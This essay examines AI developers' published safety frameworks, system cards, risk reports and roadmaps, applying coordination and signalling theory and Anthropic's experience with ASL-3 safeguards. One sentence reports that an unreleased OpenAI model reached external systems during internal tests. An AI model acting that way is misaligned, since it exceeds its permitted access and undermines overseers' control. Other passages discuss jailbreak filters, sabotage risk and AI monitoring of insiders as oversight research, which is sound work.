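# Written safety policies at AI developers: whether published goals help staff and outsiders understand the direction of safety work

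## What developers write down about safety, and who reads it

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about how they intend to keep those models from causing severe harm. Their main concerns are that a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out cyberattacks on important infrastructure, or speed up AI research until the people in charge no longer control the result. Some of the documents describe tests a company has already run. Others contain promises or plans, and a few of the plans have dates.

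A company that voluntarily publishes a plan takes a risk, because the public can see if the plan fails. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives two reasons for publishing one. It says a public plan gets its staff working toward the same goals and tells everyone else where safety work is heading. Both are claims about how a plan affects its readers, and either could be false.

### Four kinds of document

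A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks rely on if-then promises. The developer picks a level of capability that would worry it, tests its models for signs of that capability, and states in advance what it will do if a model gets there. For example, if a model reaches Meta's critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, Meta promises that "we will stop development". METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes this promise in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development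 in eight. Meta's promise does not indicate when the company expects to reach its threshold.

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the Claude 4 card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic said it had trained the model on public internet data up to March 2025, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it had generated itself. These details describe a finished product, but a card occasionally also hints at what is coming. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic noted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research.

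That difficulty led to an early risk report, a document in which a developer assesses the risks of its models and explains its decisions. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it found the judgement more subjective than it liked, so in February 2026 it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a new model. Each report covers every publicly deployed model and some that only staff can use, and it must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Risk reports are mainly about the present, but they also tell readers a little about future practice, because Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with what it has described or to report the deviation.

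A roadmap is a list of safety goals, usually with target dates, that a developer says it is working towards. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap included the goal of having a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks on Anthropic's products with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of those products. It also included a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a policy proposal on placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. These dates tell outsiders when to check whether Anthropic has met its goals, which they can't know in advance for an if-then promise, since it applies only once some condition is met.

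### From one framework to a legal requirement

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, agreeing to publish their own frameworks. Of these, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA had also published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including the French company Mistral, and notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine developers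 in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July 2026 it was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework, and it found none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

Lawmakers have started to require the safety frameworks that companies had been publishing by choice. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Anthropic supported the change partly because voluntary promises are easy to drop, and argued that a law would stop companies from abandoning them "quietly". The laws also add government bodies to the frameworks' readers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as one in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their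 claims.

As a side effect, a company may now have two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with California and European Union law. It kept the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in a separate compliance document. Someone who reads only one of a company's frameworks may miss much of its safety policy.

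### Does anyone else publish dated goals?

As of early December 2026, Anthropic appears to be the only developer with a public list of dated safety goals. The closest document from another developer is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument about the risk of operating something, and is used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI wants documentation of this kind before it continues any of its largest runs of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

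OpenAI's training safety guidelines are quite specific about procedure. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a colleague from outside the training team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, that any senior reviewer can veto the run, and that training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alert. On timing, the summary mentions only that OpenAI was putting the guidelines into practice and expected them to keep changing over the following weeks. An outsider can therefore tell the direction of OpenAI's safety work but has no date for checking whether the guidelines are fully in place.

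OpenAI's other publications from the period are similar. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release. In a list of policy intentions, OpenAI committed to working with other developers on industry standards and to advocating international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. It set no deadline for either.

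Most of the direct evidence about safety roadmaps comes from one company, and much of it is that company's account of itself.

### The two claims, taken apart

Anthropic opens its Roadmap with two hopes, one of which concerns its own staff. Many of the goals require people in different departments to work together, and Anthropic wants the public list to act as a "forcing function", something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. The pressure comes from the embarrassment of missing a goal in public. The Responsible Scaling Policy explains more openly why staff might need that pressure: the work can require sacrifices from parts of the company and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

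Anthropic also hopes other developers will take inspiration from its goals and publish their own, and it thinks policymakers and customers should know where safety practices are headed.

Either hope depends on five things. Someone has to read the document, understand it, expect the company to really attempt what it wrote, and do something differently as a result. The company's practice also has to match the text, or the reader has acted on bad information. If each step had a hypothetical four-in-five chance of succeeding, and the steps were independent, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The steps are not really independent, since staff who watch the company miss its goals will presumably stop believing in the next ones.

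Anthropic's Roadmap goal "eyes on everything" is also due on 1 January 2027. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. An engineer on a team that has little to do with security would have to know that the goal exists, work out which of the team's systems count as critical, expect managers to still care in December when a product launch is also due, and then spend days on logging that nobody outside the company will see. If most such engineers log only the easy systems, Anthropic may be able to call the goal nearly finished while the awkward ones remain unlogged.

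Outsiders go through the same steps with less information, but some clearly do read the policies. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that a passage about AI doubling the rate of progress could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic reworded it within six weeks to specify capabilities. This is decent evidence that people were reading closely and that even close readers could not tell what the passage meant.

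Belief in the companies' stated commitments looks weaker. The seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's index judged that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. The index concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Customers and legislators may be more trusting than these experts, or may never have thought about whether to believe the commitments.

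Anthropic (2026) credits its first framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. The order of events is consistent with this, but METR had introduced the idea in the same year, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed. The more specific hope that other developers would publish roadmaps does not seem to have been met in the nine months since Anthropic first published its own.

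### Five ways a document can fall short

The most common complaint about written safety policies is that they are vague. The Future of Life Institute faults even the updated frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, which leaves readers unable to tell what would count as crossing one. Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative thresholds, arguing that the science of measuring these risks is young and a fixed number could soon be wrong.

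The public version of a document can also be redacted. Anthropic removes parts of its Roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, while its staff get the full text. The Responsible Scaling Policy contains a useful test for when redaction has gone too far. A risk report counts as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

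Safety documents can also become outdated. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged its safety rulebook was outdated and began rewriting it, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal tests. Some parts of a document can become outdated before others. Anthropic's Roadmap of October 2026 still contained a description of "today's capabilities" dated 22 February, and one section still used the name of a security project that the update log on the same page had dropped. Frequent revision, however, makes more work for readers. METR's *Published company policies*, an index meant to help people compare and criticise these texts, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework in under three years, five of them from 2026.

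Developers sometimes make safety promises they cannot keep. In its earlier framework, Anthropic anticipated safeguards that would stop even the most capable states from stealing a model. By February 2026 the company had concluded that it might be unable to build such safeguards on its own. It cited a study by the research institute RAND that described the strictest of its security standards as "currently not possible".

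Finally, a company may not follow what it wrote. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and admitted to several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed no more than minimal risk, which is believable for the three-day delay. It responded to the delay by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushed tests are worse. An outsider who saw only that the next round was on time would not know that the interval had changed.

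### Hard commitments and public goals

Until February 2026, the core of Anthropic's framework was a hard commitment, meaning a duty that a company says it will meet or else stop some activity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 introduced Roadmap goals, which Anthropic calls public goals. These are published targets that the company says it will try to meet and report on. If Anthropic misses one, the only stated penalty is that it has to admit it.

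The new policy still requires Anthropic to keep a Roadmap and publish risk reports, but not to achieve what is on the Roadmap. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has a model that can automate AI research, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold that triggered its if-then promise. The hardest safeguards might need help from governments that were showing little interest. And if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. The Future of Life Institute's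 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. They called this a "moving goalpost" and wanted Anthropic to reverse its decision.

Under the old wording, if Anthropic launched a dangerous enough model, readers could infer that it believed the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic can now launch a model however many Roadmap goals it has missed. But the Roadmap gives readers a better idea of what the company plans to do, because it names projects and dates, while the old policy left its later safety levels largely undefined.

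The change also weakens Anthropic's best evidence for the claim about its own staff. As an example of a forcing function that has worked, the company cites its ASL-3 safeguards, which it activated in May 2025 and which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It had published its plans for them in October 2024 as "non-binding descriptions", which were in a sense a small roadmap. But it had also made a hard commitment not to launch a model past the threshold without the safeguards. People in different departments may have cooperated because the plans were public, or because the model could not have launched otherwise. Under the Roadmap, the plans are still public, but a launch no longer depends on them.

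## Theory: how a public goal coordinates people, and when it misleads them

Because no launch depends on meeting them, Anthropic's Roadmap goals can affect its staff only through what people know, what they expect of one another, and how much they mind missing a target in public. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of influence for decades, mostly in central banking, advertising and protest movements. Their theories apply to a safety roadmap only by analogy, and the analogy fails in at least one important respect.

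### Knowing that everyone else knows

Suppose a manager tells forty engineers, privately and one at a time, that the company wants all its critical systems logged by 1 January. Each engineer knows the goal but not whether the other thirty-nine know it. If the logs are only useful when nearly every team keeps them, an engineer who is unsure about the others has a good reason to wait. If the manager instead announces the same goal at a meeting, each engineer also sees the others hear it, and so has less reason to wait.

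The meeting produces common knowledge, which the political scientist Michael Chwe defines in *Rational Ritual* (2001) as something that everyone in a group knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. In one of his examples, two colleagues are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement calls to them both to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. Both may hear the call and still stay on, because neither can tell whether the other heard it. If their eyes meet at that moment, they get off. Similarly, an open copy of an email shows every recipient who else got it, while a blind copy delivers the same text but hides the other recipients.

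The difference matters for bad news as well. Chwe recalls that major riots followed when Anwar Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in Egypt in 1977. The government later made the loaves gradually smaller and mixed in cheaper corn flour. People could notice the change without being able to tell how many others had noticed it. A developer that has published a goal with a target date will find it harder to weaken the goal in this way, at least if people are watching the date.

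Publicity solves only some problems, though. In what Chwe calls a coordination problem, each person wants to take part if enough others do, so it helps if everyone knows that the others have heard about the goal too. In a free-rider problem, people would rather leave the work to others, however many take part. Announcing the goal publicly won't change that, so someone has to reward people for taking part or punish them for not doing so.

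An AI developer probably has some teams that would happily log their systems if the others did, and these teams need only some assurance that the others will. Other teams, such as one with a product launch in December, may prefer to skip the logging whatever anyone else does. A public goal can influence those teams only through embarrassment. Embarrassment also takes some coordination, because people usually join in a punishment only if others will, and one engineer who complains about a missed goal is easy to ignore.

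*Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes a case in which a public promise changed what people wanted to do. Footbinding in China lasted for over a thousand years, partly because a family that stopped would have had trouble finding a husband for its daughter. Reformers got families to pledge publicly that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The practice collapsed within a generation. The promise about sons made it easier for daughters with unbound feet to find husbands, and a list of safety goals has no obvious equivalent to that promise.

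### Does publicity work in practice?

Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tested the idea in a Mexican village with an audio soap opera against violence towards women. The village loudspeaker broadcast the programme, but hills blocked the sound from some houses. Arias invited a random selection of those houses to hear the programme privately on CD. Some villagers within the loudspeaker's range were also invited to a community meeting where it was played. In a survey of 340 people, private listening had no detectable effect, while public broadcasting reduced acceptance of the violence. Access to the loudspeaker was not randomly assigned, so the comparison assumes that the two parts of the village were otherwise alike. Arias found them similar on the characteristics he measured.

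The broadcast also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline. A company's staff might react similarly to a long list of unfinished safeguards.

Laboratory results are less clear-cut. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* (Association for Psychological Science) describes an experiment in which participants had to decide whether to make hot dog buns without being sure that a butcher would make hot dogs. Only about 10% took the risk when they had private knowledge of that day's price, compared with just under half when they also knew something about what the butcher knew. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) reviews this kind of research and concludes that public announcements get people to coordinate far more often than such partial knowledge does.

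Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, found something different when 90 students in Rome played a game in pairs, with a new random partner each round. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. Two players who both chose 7 earned 13 points each, and two who both chose 1 earned 7 each, but a player who chose 7 while the partner chose 1 got only 1 point. With no advice, pairs reached the best outcome 13.8% of the time. This rose to 27.3% when each student's screen showed a suggestion to pick 7, and to only 28.8% when the experimenter read the suggestion aloud to the room. It reached 52% when partners sent each other the suggestion and confirmed that they had read it.

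Only 18 students heard the suggestion read aloud, and they heard it once, while the group with confirmations exchanged messages before every round. But the group with confirmations was already ahead in the first round after the advice, when 80% of them chose 7, compared with 60% of those who had heard it aloud. Larger groups may behave differently. *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, 2009) used a similar game in which earlier players left advice for later ones. Devetag and colleagues report that groups in that game did well only when someone read the advice aloud, and reached the worst outcome when everyone got the same advice only in writing.

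A roadmap on a company's website is more like the written advice. Everyone can open it, but nobody sees anyone else doing so. Staff may also overestimate how much of their knowledge is shared. De Freitas and colleagues asked people whether characters in short stories could justifiably hold endlessly nested beliefs about each other's knowledge. When the characters had witnessed an event together, 63% agreed. When one character had learned of the event without the other knowing, 23% still agreed, although the inference was wrong. Holden Karnofsky has described common knowledge at Anthropic, where he works, but the experiments suggest a simple improvement for any developer. Five team leads who tell each other "we have read this and are doing it" may achieve more than publication alone.

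### Why people lean too hard on a shared document

Successful coordination can cause trouble if the document is wrong. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models this for economies, in which traders and firms all watch the same announcements. Teams at a developer could face the same problem when each has to decide when its part of a safeguard must be ready. Nobody knows the right date, but every team sees the date in the company's roadmap and has an estimate from its own work.

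The teams want to be right, and they also want to be in step with one another. Let r, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight they put on being in step. Let a be the precision of the roadmap's date and b the precision of each team's own estimate, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. A higher number therefore means less noise. Morris and Shin show that if everyone responds sensibly to everyone else, there is a single possible outcome. Each team plans for a weighted average of the two dates, and the weight on the roadmap is

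a / (a + b(1 − r)).

The expected squared error of the plans is

[a + b(1 − r)²] / [a + b(1 − r)]².

A team that cared only about being right would give the roadmap a weight of a/(a + b). The factor 1 − r reduces the weight on the team's own estimate, so the roadmap gets more weight than its accuracy justifies.

Suppose b = 9 and r = 0.75, with time measured in months of 30 days. A team's own estimate is then typically off by a third of a month, or ten days.

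| Precision of the roadmap (a) | Weight teams give it | Weight its accuracy deserves | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No roadmap (0) | 0% | 0% | 0.111 | 10 days |
| Poor (1) | 31% | 10% | 0.148 | 11.5 days |
| Break-even (4.5) | 67% | 33% | 0.111 | 10 days |
| Good (9) | 80% | 50% | 0.076 | 8.2 days |

The poor roadmap is typically off by a month, and the plans are worse with it than with no roadmap. Publishing a roadmap helps only if its precision, a, exceeds 4.5, half the precision of the teams' own estimates. Even the poor roadmap contains some useful information, and it does harm only because teams give it too much weight. If they gave it only the 10% it deserves, their expected squared error would fall to 0.100, slightly lower than without it.

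To see why sensible people would do that, take a team whose own estimate is 30 days later than the poor roadmap's date. It gives the roadmap 10% of the weight, so its best guess at the right date is 27 days after the published one. But matching the other teams' plans counts for three-quarters of what it cares about, so it also has to predict what they will do. They have seen the same roadmap, and their own estimates probably cluster around the right date, so it expects their best guesses to average about 24 days after the published date. It expects those teams, in turn, to predict an average of about 22 days for each other. Each further round of prediction ends up closer to the roadmap's date, because the roadmap is the only thing every team has seen. The team therefore plans for about 21 days after the published date, although it believes that 27 is right.

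Morris and Shin stress that everyone in their model is rational. They also point out that people who are going to follow the public signal have less reason to gather information of their own. An engineer who knows that every plan will end up close to the roadmap's date may not spend a week working out a better date.

### How unusual is the harm?

Many readers took the result as an argument against openness at central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the model but thought it supported openness. A small improvement in the public signal does harm only if a/b is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never greater than one-eighth. Harm therefore requires the variance of the public signal's error to be more than eight times that of a person's own information. It cannot occur if people put half or less of their weight on being in step with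 others.

The worked example is close to the worst case. The expression reaches its maximum at r = 0.75, and the poor roadmap's precision is one-ninth of the teams' own. Publishing is better than not publishing when a exceeds b(2r − 1). That threshold is always below b, so a document at least as accurate as its readers' own information will always help. Svensson also doubts that anyone faces a choice between a public signal and none. A company without a roadmap would still have last year's plan and its chief executive's statements in interviews.

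Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in their reply on *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but noted that the break-even point can be high if people care about little except matching one another. In the worked example, increasing r to 0.95 would raise the break-even point from 4.5 to 8.1. They also questioned the original model's assumption that errors in public and private information are unrelated. Everyone, including whoever writes the document, may believe the same mistaken conventional wisdom.

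In their example, a central bank has one signal contaminated by the shared mistake and one clean signal. Its best estimate combines both and is more accurate than the clean signal alone, but publishing it can leave people further from the truth. With r = 0.5 and fairly strong contamination, their formula gives an expected squared error of about 0.39, against 0.35 if the bank publishes only the clean signal. Svensson considered contamination half as strong more sensible, which lowers the error from publishing the best estimate to 0.20. Whether publishing the best estimate helps therefore depends on how much of the readers' mistake the publisher shares. A safety roadmap could easily share a lot of it. If everyone at a company assumes that some kind of attack is a year away, the people drafting the roadmap will hear this from the engineers, and the engineers will then read it in the roadmap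 as confirmation.

Morris and colleagues also worry that a central bank that shapes the market's beliefs very effectively may find only its own views when it looks to the market for information. A manager has the same problem if they ask ten teams whether 1 January is realistic and get back ten plans built around that date. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against publication is considerably stronger if the central bank can also act on the economy directly. A developer's management can likewise assign people and money without publishing anything.

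Whether a real roadmap is accurate enough to help more than it misleads depends partly on the goal. Morris and Shin grant that central bankers know their own intentions well, and Svensson thinks this makes publication safer. Anthropic's deadline for a policy proposal depends mostly on its intentions. But its date for having AI search all its critical records depends on technical difficulties that some engineers may understand better than whoever chose the date.

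There is a more basic reason not to apply Morris and Shin's warning unchanged to a company's staff. In their model, people compete to match each other's actions, and one person's gain is another's loss, so coordination has no value for the group. This assumption may be fair for traders trying to guess each other's trades, but it poorly describes teams building parts of one safeguard, which may be useless until all the parts are finished.

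Suppose instead that the company cares about the same things as the teams. Its loss is 1 − r times the squared error of a plan, plus r times the squared distance between that plan and the average one. The teams behave as before, but the expected loss is now (1 − r) / (a + b(1 − r)), which falls as the roadmap becomes more precise. With the same numbers as before, it is 0.111 without a roadmap, 0.077 with the poor one and 0.022 with the good one. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) confirms more generally that wanting to coordinate makes people more sensitive to public information. Whether they become too sensitive depends on what coordination is worth to the group.

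The poor roadmap moves the teams further from the right date but closer to one another, which is an improvement under these assumptions. The improvement would be smaller if the safeguard had been needed a month earlier and every team finished late. Investors or journalists who repeat a developer's timetable because everyone else does are closer to Morris and Shin's original case, since society gains little from their agreement.

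### What outsiders can believe

The roadmap in these examples is inaccurate but honest. A developer may also want its readers to believe something untrue, and it loses very little by saying it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the title term for statements that affect people's payoffs only through the responses they prompt.

Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If she would enjoy a demanding job only when she is good at it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from what she says about her ability. A developer talking to customers and legislators is probably somewhere in between. It would like them to think its safety work is going a bit better than it is, but a customer who relies on a safeguard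 that doesn't exist could cost it a lot of money.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when two sides' interests only partly align, the informed side may reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose progress on a safeguard is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer wants readers to believe a figure as close as possible to 10 points above the truth. Readers cannot rely on exact figures, because a developer at 40 would report 50 if they took its figures at face value, and 60 if they learned to subtract 10.

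But readers can rely on two vague phrases. If "early stage" means anything below 30 and "well advanced" means anything above, readers will guess the middle of whichever range they hear, 15 or 65. A developer at 25 would like them to guess 35. A guess of 15 is closer to that than a guess of 65, so the developer does best to admit that its work is at an early stage. Readers can rely on at most two such ranges when the bias is 10 points, and nothing the developer says can inform them when it is 25 points or more.

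A vague roadmap is therefore not necessarily careless or evasive, because readers might have no good reason to believe a more precise one. The argument assumes that readers know roughly how far the developer would like to mislead them, and that nobody later checks what the developer said. It also allows a worse outcome, in which readers ignore everything the developer says and the developer, knowing this, says whatever it likes. Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language rarely behave this way, and that listeners instead start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

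### What silence gives away

A more hopeful theory for readers assumes that a developer can keep quiet but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) traces it to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose again that progress is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, but now the developer can either prove its figure or say nothing. If readers assume that silent developers are average, every developer above 50 will want to prove its figure. The silent ones then average 25, so those above 25 will want to prove theirs too. This continues until only a developer at zero has nothing to gain from speaking, so readers can take silence to mean a score of zero.

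This works only if the developer can prove its claims, and can do so without any burden. Readers must know that the developer has the information and which way it wants to sway them. They must also notice its silence and assume the worst, and whether they do is a question for experiments. Small changes to these conditions matter. If proving a figure hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points of reputation, any developer scoring below 20 will stay silent, and readers can no longer tell a score of 19 from a score of zero. Readers learn even less if the silence could have an innocent reason. A reader who accepts that some of Anthropic's redactions are there to thwart attackers cannot assume that the missing text is embarrassing.

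### Which theory fits a goal the company grades itself?

When a developer publishes a goal, outsiders cannot verify that the company means to pursue it. The goal is cheap talk at this point, although publishing it may make it slightly more believable, because the company's own staff can hold the company to it. Once the target date arrives, outsiders can check some goals but not others.

Anyone can check whether Anthropic has published its policy proposal on independent evaluators by the deadline. The company could not plausibly claim to have published it if it hadn't, so the silence argument applies quite well. The "Eyes on everything" goal is harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic decides which of its development work counts as critical and whether its AI searches that work well enough, and it keeps the records internally. If Anthropic announces that it has met this goal, outsiders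 will again have mostly the company's word to judge by.

They will have more than talk to judge, because a false announcement could harm the company. Many employees would know it was false, and one of them might tell a journalist or a regulator. Kartik's model covers this case, which falls between the two theories because a speaker can lie but faces a penalty for it. Vague wording makes lying less risky. For example, an employee could easily show that a company had not logged every system on a published list, but would struggle to show that it had not logged everything "critical".

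A deadline helps readers interpret a developer's silence, even when the goal is loosely worded. Without one, a developer that says nothing about a goal may not have started on it yet. Anthropic has promised to report its progress on its logging goal, which has a deadline of 1 January 2027. If it says nothing after that date, readers can reasonably suspect that it missed the goal.

### Can vague wording hold people together?

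Crawford and Sobel explain vagueness by the speaker's interests. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg defended it on other grounds in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984). He argued that people who disagree can unite behind an abstract statement while each keeps a private interpretation. Vague wording also lets an organisation adapt more easily to new circumstances, and lets a speaker deny an interpretation that proves unwelcome.

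A phrase such as "keep the risk acceptable" could plausibly help people at an AI developer cooperate even when they disagree about how much delay safety justifies. A safety researcher who would accept a year's delay and a product manager who would not accept a month's can both support it, and they may work together well for a long time. If the company replaced the phrase with a number, one of them might leave. The theory of common knowledge does not rule out this benefit, since people often cooperate on a task without agreeing about why it matters.

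A public goal can mislead people whose work has to fit together if they interpret it differently. Chwe observes that common knowledge requires shared symbols, so that people know how others will understand a message as well as that they received it. Suppose one team takes "critical AI development work" to mean the largest training runs, while another takes it to include the tools that staff use to approve those runs. If each assumes that the other is covering the approval tools, both teams can report success on 1 January and leave those tools unlogged. They might have asked each other what a private instruction meant, but they have less reason to ask about a public goal that everyone seems to have accepted.

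In Morris and Shin's terms, vagueness has one advantage, because people who interpret a bad document differently will not all make the same mistake. But they also lose the benefit of coordinating, which was the reason for publishing the goal to staff. The deniability that Eisenberg describes is awkward in a goal that the company grades itself, because the company can choose the easiest interpretation after the deadline has passed.

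Anthropic's quick rewording of its ambiguous passage on doubling the rate of AI progress is a small test of Eisenberg's argument. The company evidently did not value the ambiguity, though the passage was a technical definition, and choosing one meaning may not have upset anyone important. The argument seems strongest for a company's stated reasons for a goal and much weaker for the goal itself. Two teams can log the same systems by the same date while disagreeing about why, but they have to agree on which systems to log.

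## One developer's record: what written goals changed inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have worked towards a written goal while disagreeing about what it meant. Holden Karnofsky described this in February 2026, on the day the company released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of the new version. He gave his own view, not the company's.

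He was well placed to see how the policy affected the people who had to carry it out, because he advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person at Anthropic responsible for the policy, and teams asked him what it required of them. He can report what people argued about and what seemed to change their minds, but he can't know what they would have done without a policy. He had also been pushing for the new version for about a year, so his history of the old one is also an argument for replacing it. The successes he describes are reasons to keep publishing safety goals, and the failures are reasons to drop the old commitment to pause development. He may have drawn those lessons from the record, or they may have affected what he remembered. Readers can at least compare parts of his account with Anthropic's public change log.

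### Getting a whole company to block jailbreaks

Karnofsky's examples all involve AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy used this name for the safeguards it required at each level of capability. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. It includes a deployment standard, which aims to prevent misuse, and a security standard, which aims to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy.

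To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to make its models resistant to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to help with something it should refuse. Its researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that check what users send to a model and what it sends back. According to Karnofsky, they prioritized this work largely because of pressure from the policy.

Engineers also had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them whenever the filters changed. Staff had to respond to customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decide which customers deserved an exemption. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. The people doing this work had different managers, other priorities, and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

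Karnofsky thinks that without something like the policy, only some of them would have worked on the problem, and the protection would have been weak because so many things have to go right at once. The written goal gave them a shared reason to act. He thinks most of its force came from common knowledge at the company that Anthropic had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it. Anyone who endangered it could therefore expect friction and perhaps a complaint to someone more senior.

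The theory of common knowledge would predict this, but Karnofsky also describes much ordinary management. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company and met regularly with people from many departments. Those meetings resemble the repeated confirmations in Rome, which helped the students much more than a single announcement did. A company that published the same goal without giving anyone that job might benefit much less.

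Publicity may not explain the whole effect either, because a hard commitment also backed this goal. Karnofsky plays down the commitment, arguing that the old policy never really made people sacrifice all their other objectives. That argument is fairly weak, because the threat of a blocked launch could frighten people into cooperating long before they had to sacrifice everything else.

He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, because the filters protect against a narrow set of uses and the same people might have done more valuable work. If he is right about the cause, a written goal can change what a large company does, but the company still has to choose the right goal.

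### One security standard, two interpretations

The security standard had a more mixed effect. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic expand its security work faster and pay more attention to protecting model weights. Much of the effort went into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how quickly data can leave the company's systems. A large model's weights are very large files, so a thief who can only copy them out slowly is more likely to be caught.

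Staff disagreed about whom they were trying to stop. Some believed even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others believed the standard did not cover such employees. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met this lower bar even without the bandwidth controls, one of its main security projects, although he still considers them a reasonable bet.

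The change log suggests that the people with the stricter interpretation had a good case. Before May 2025, according to Anthropic, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. On 14 May the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision, but an engineer who had spent the spring trying to make theft impossible for a skilled colleague would probably not have considered it minor.

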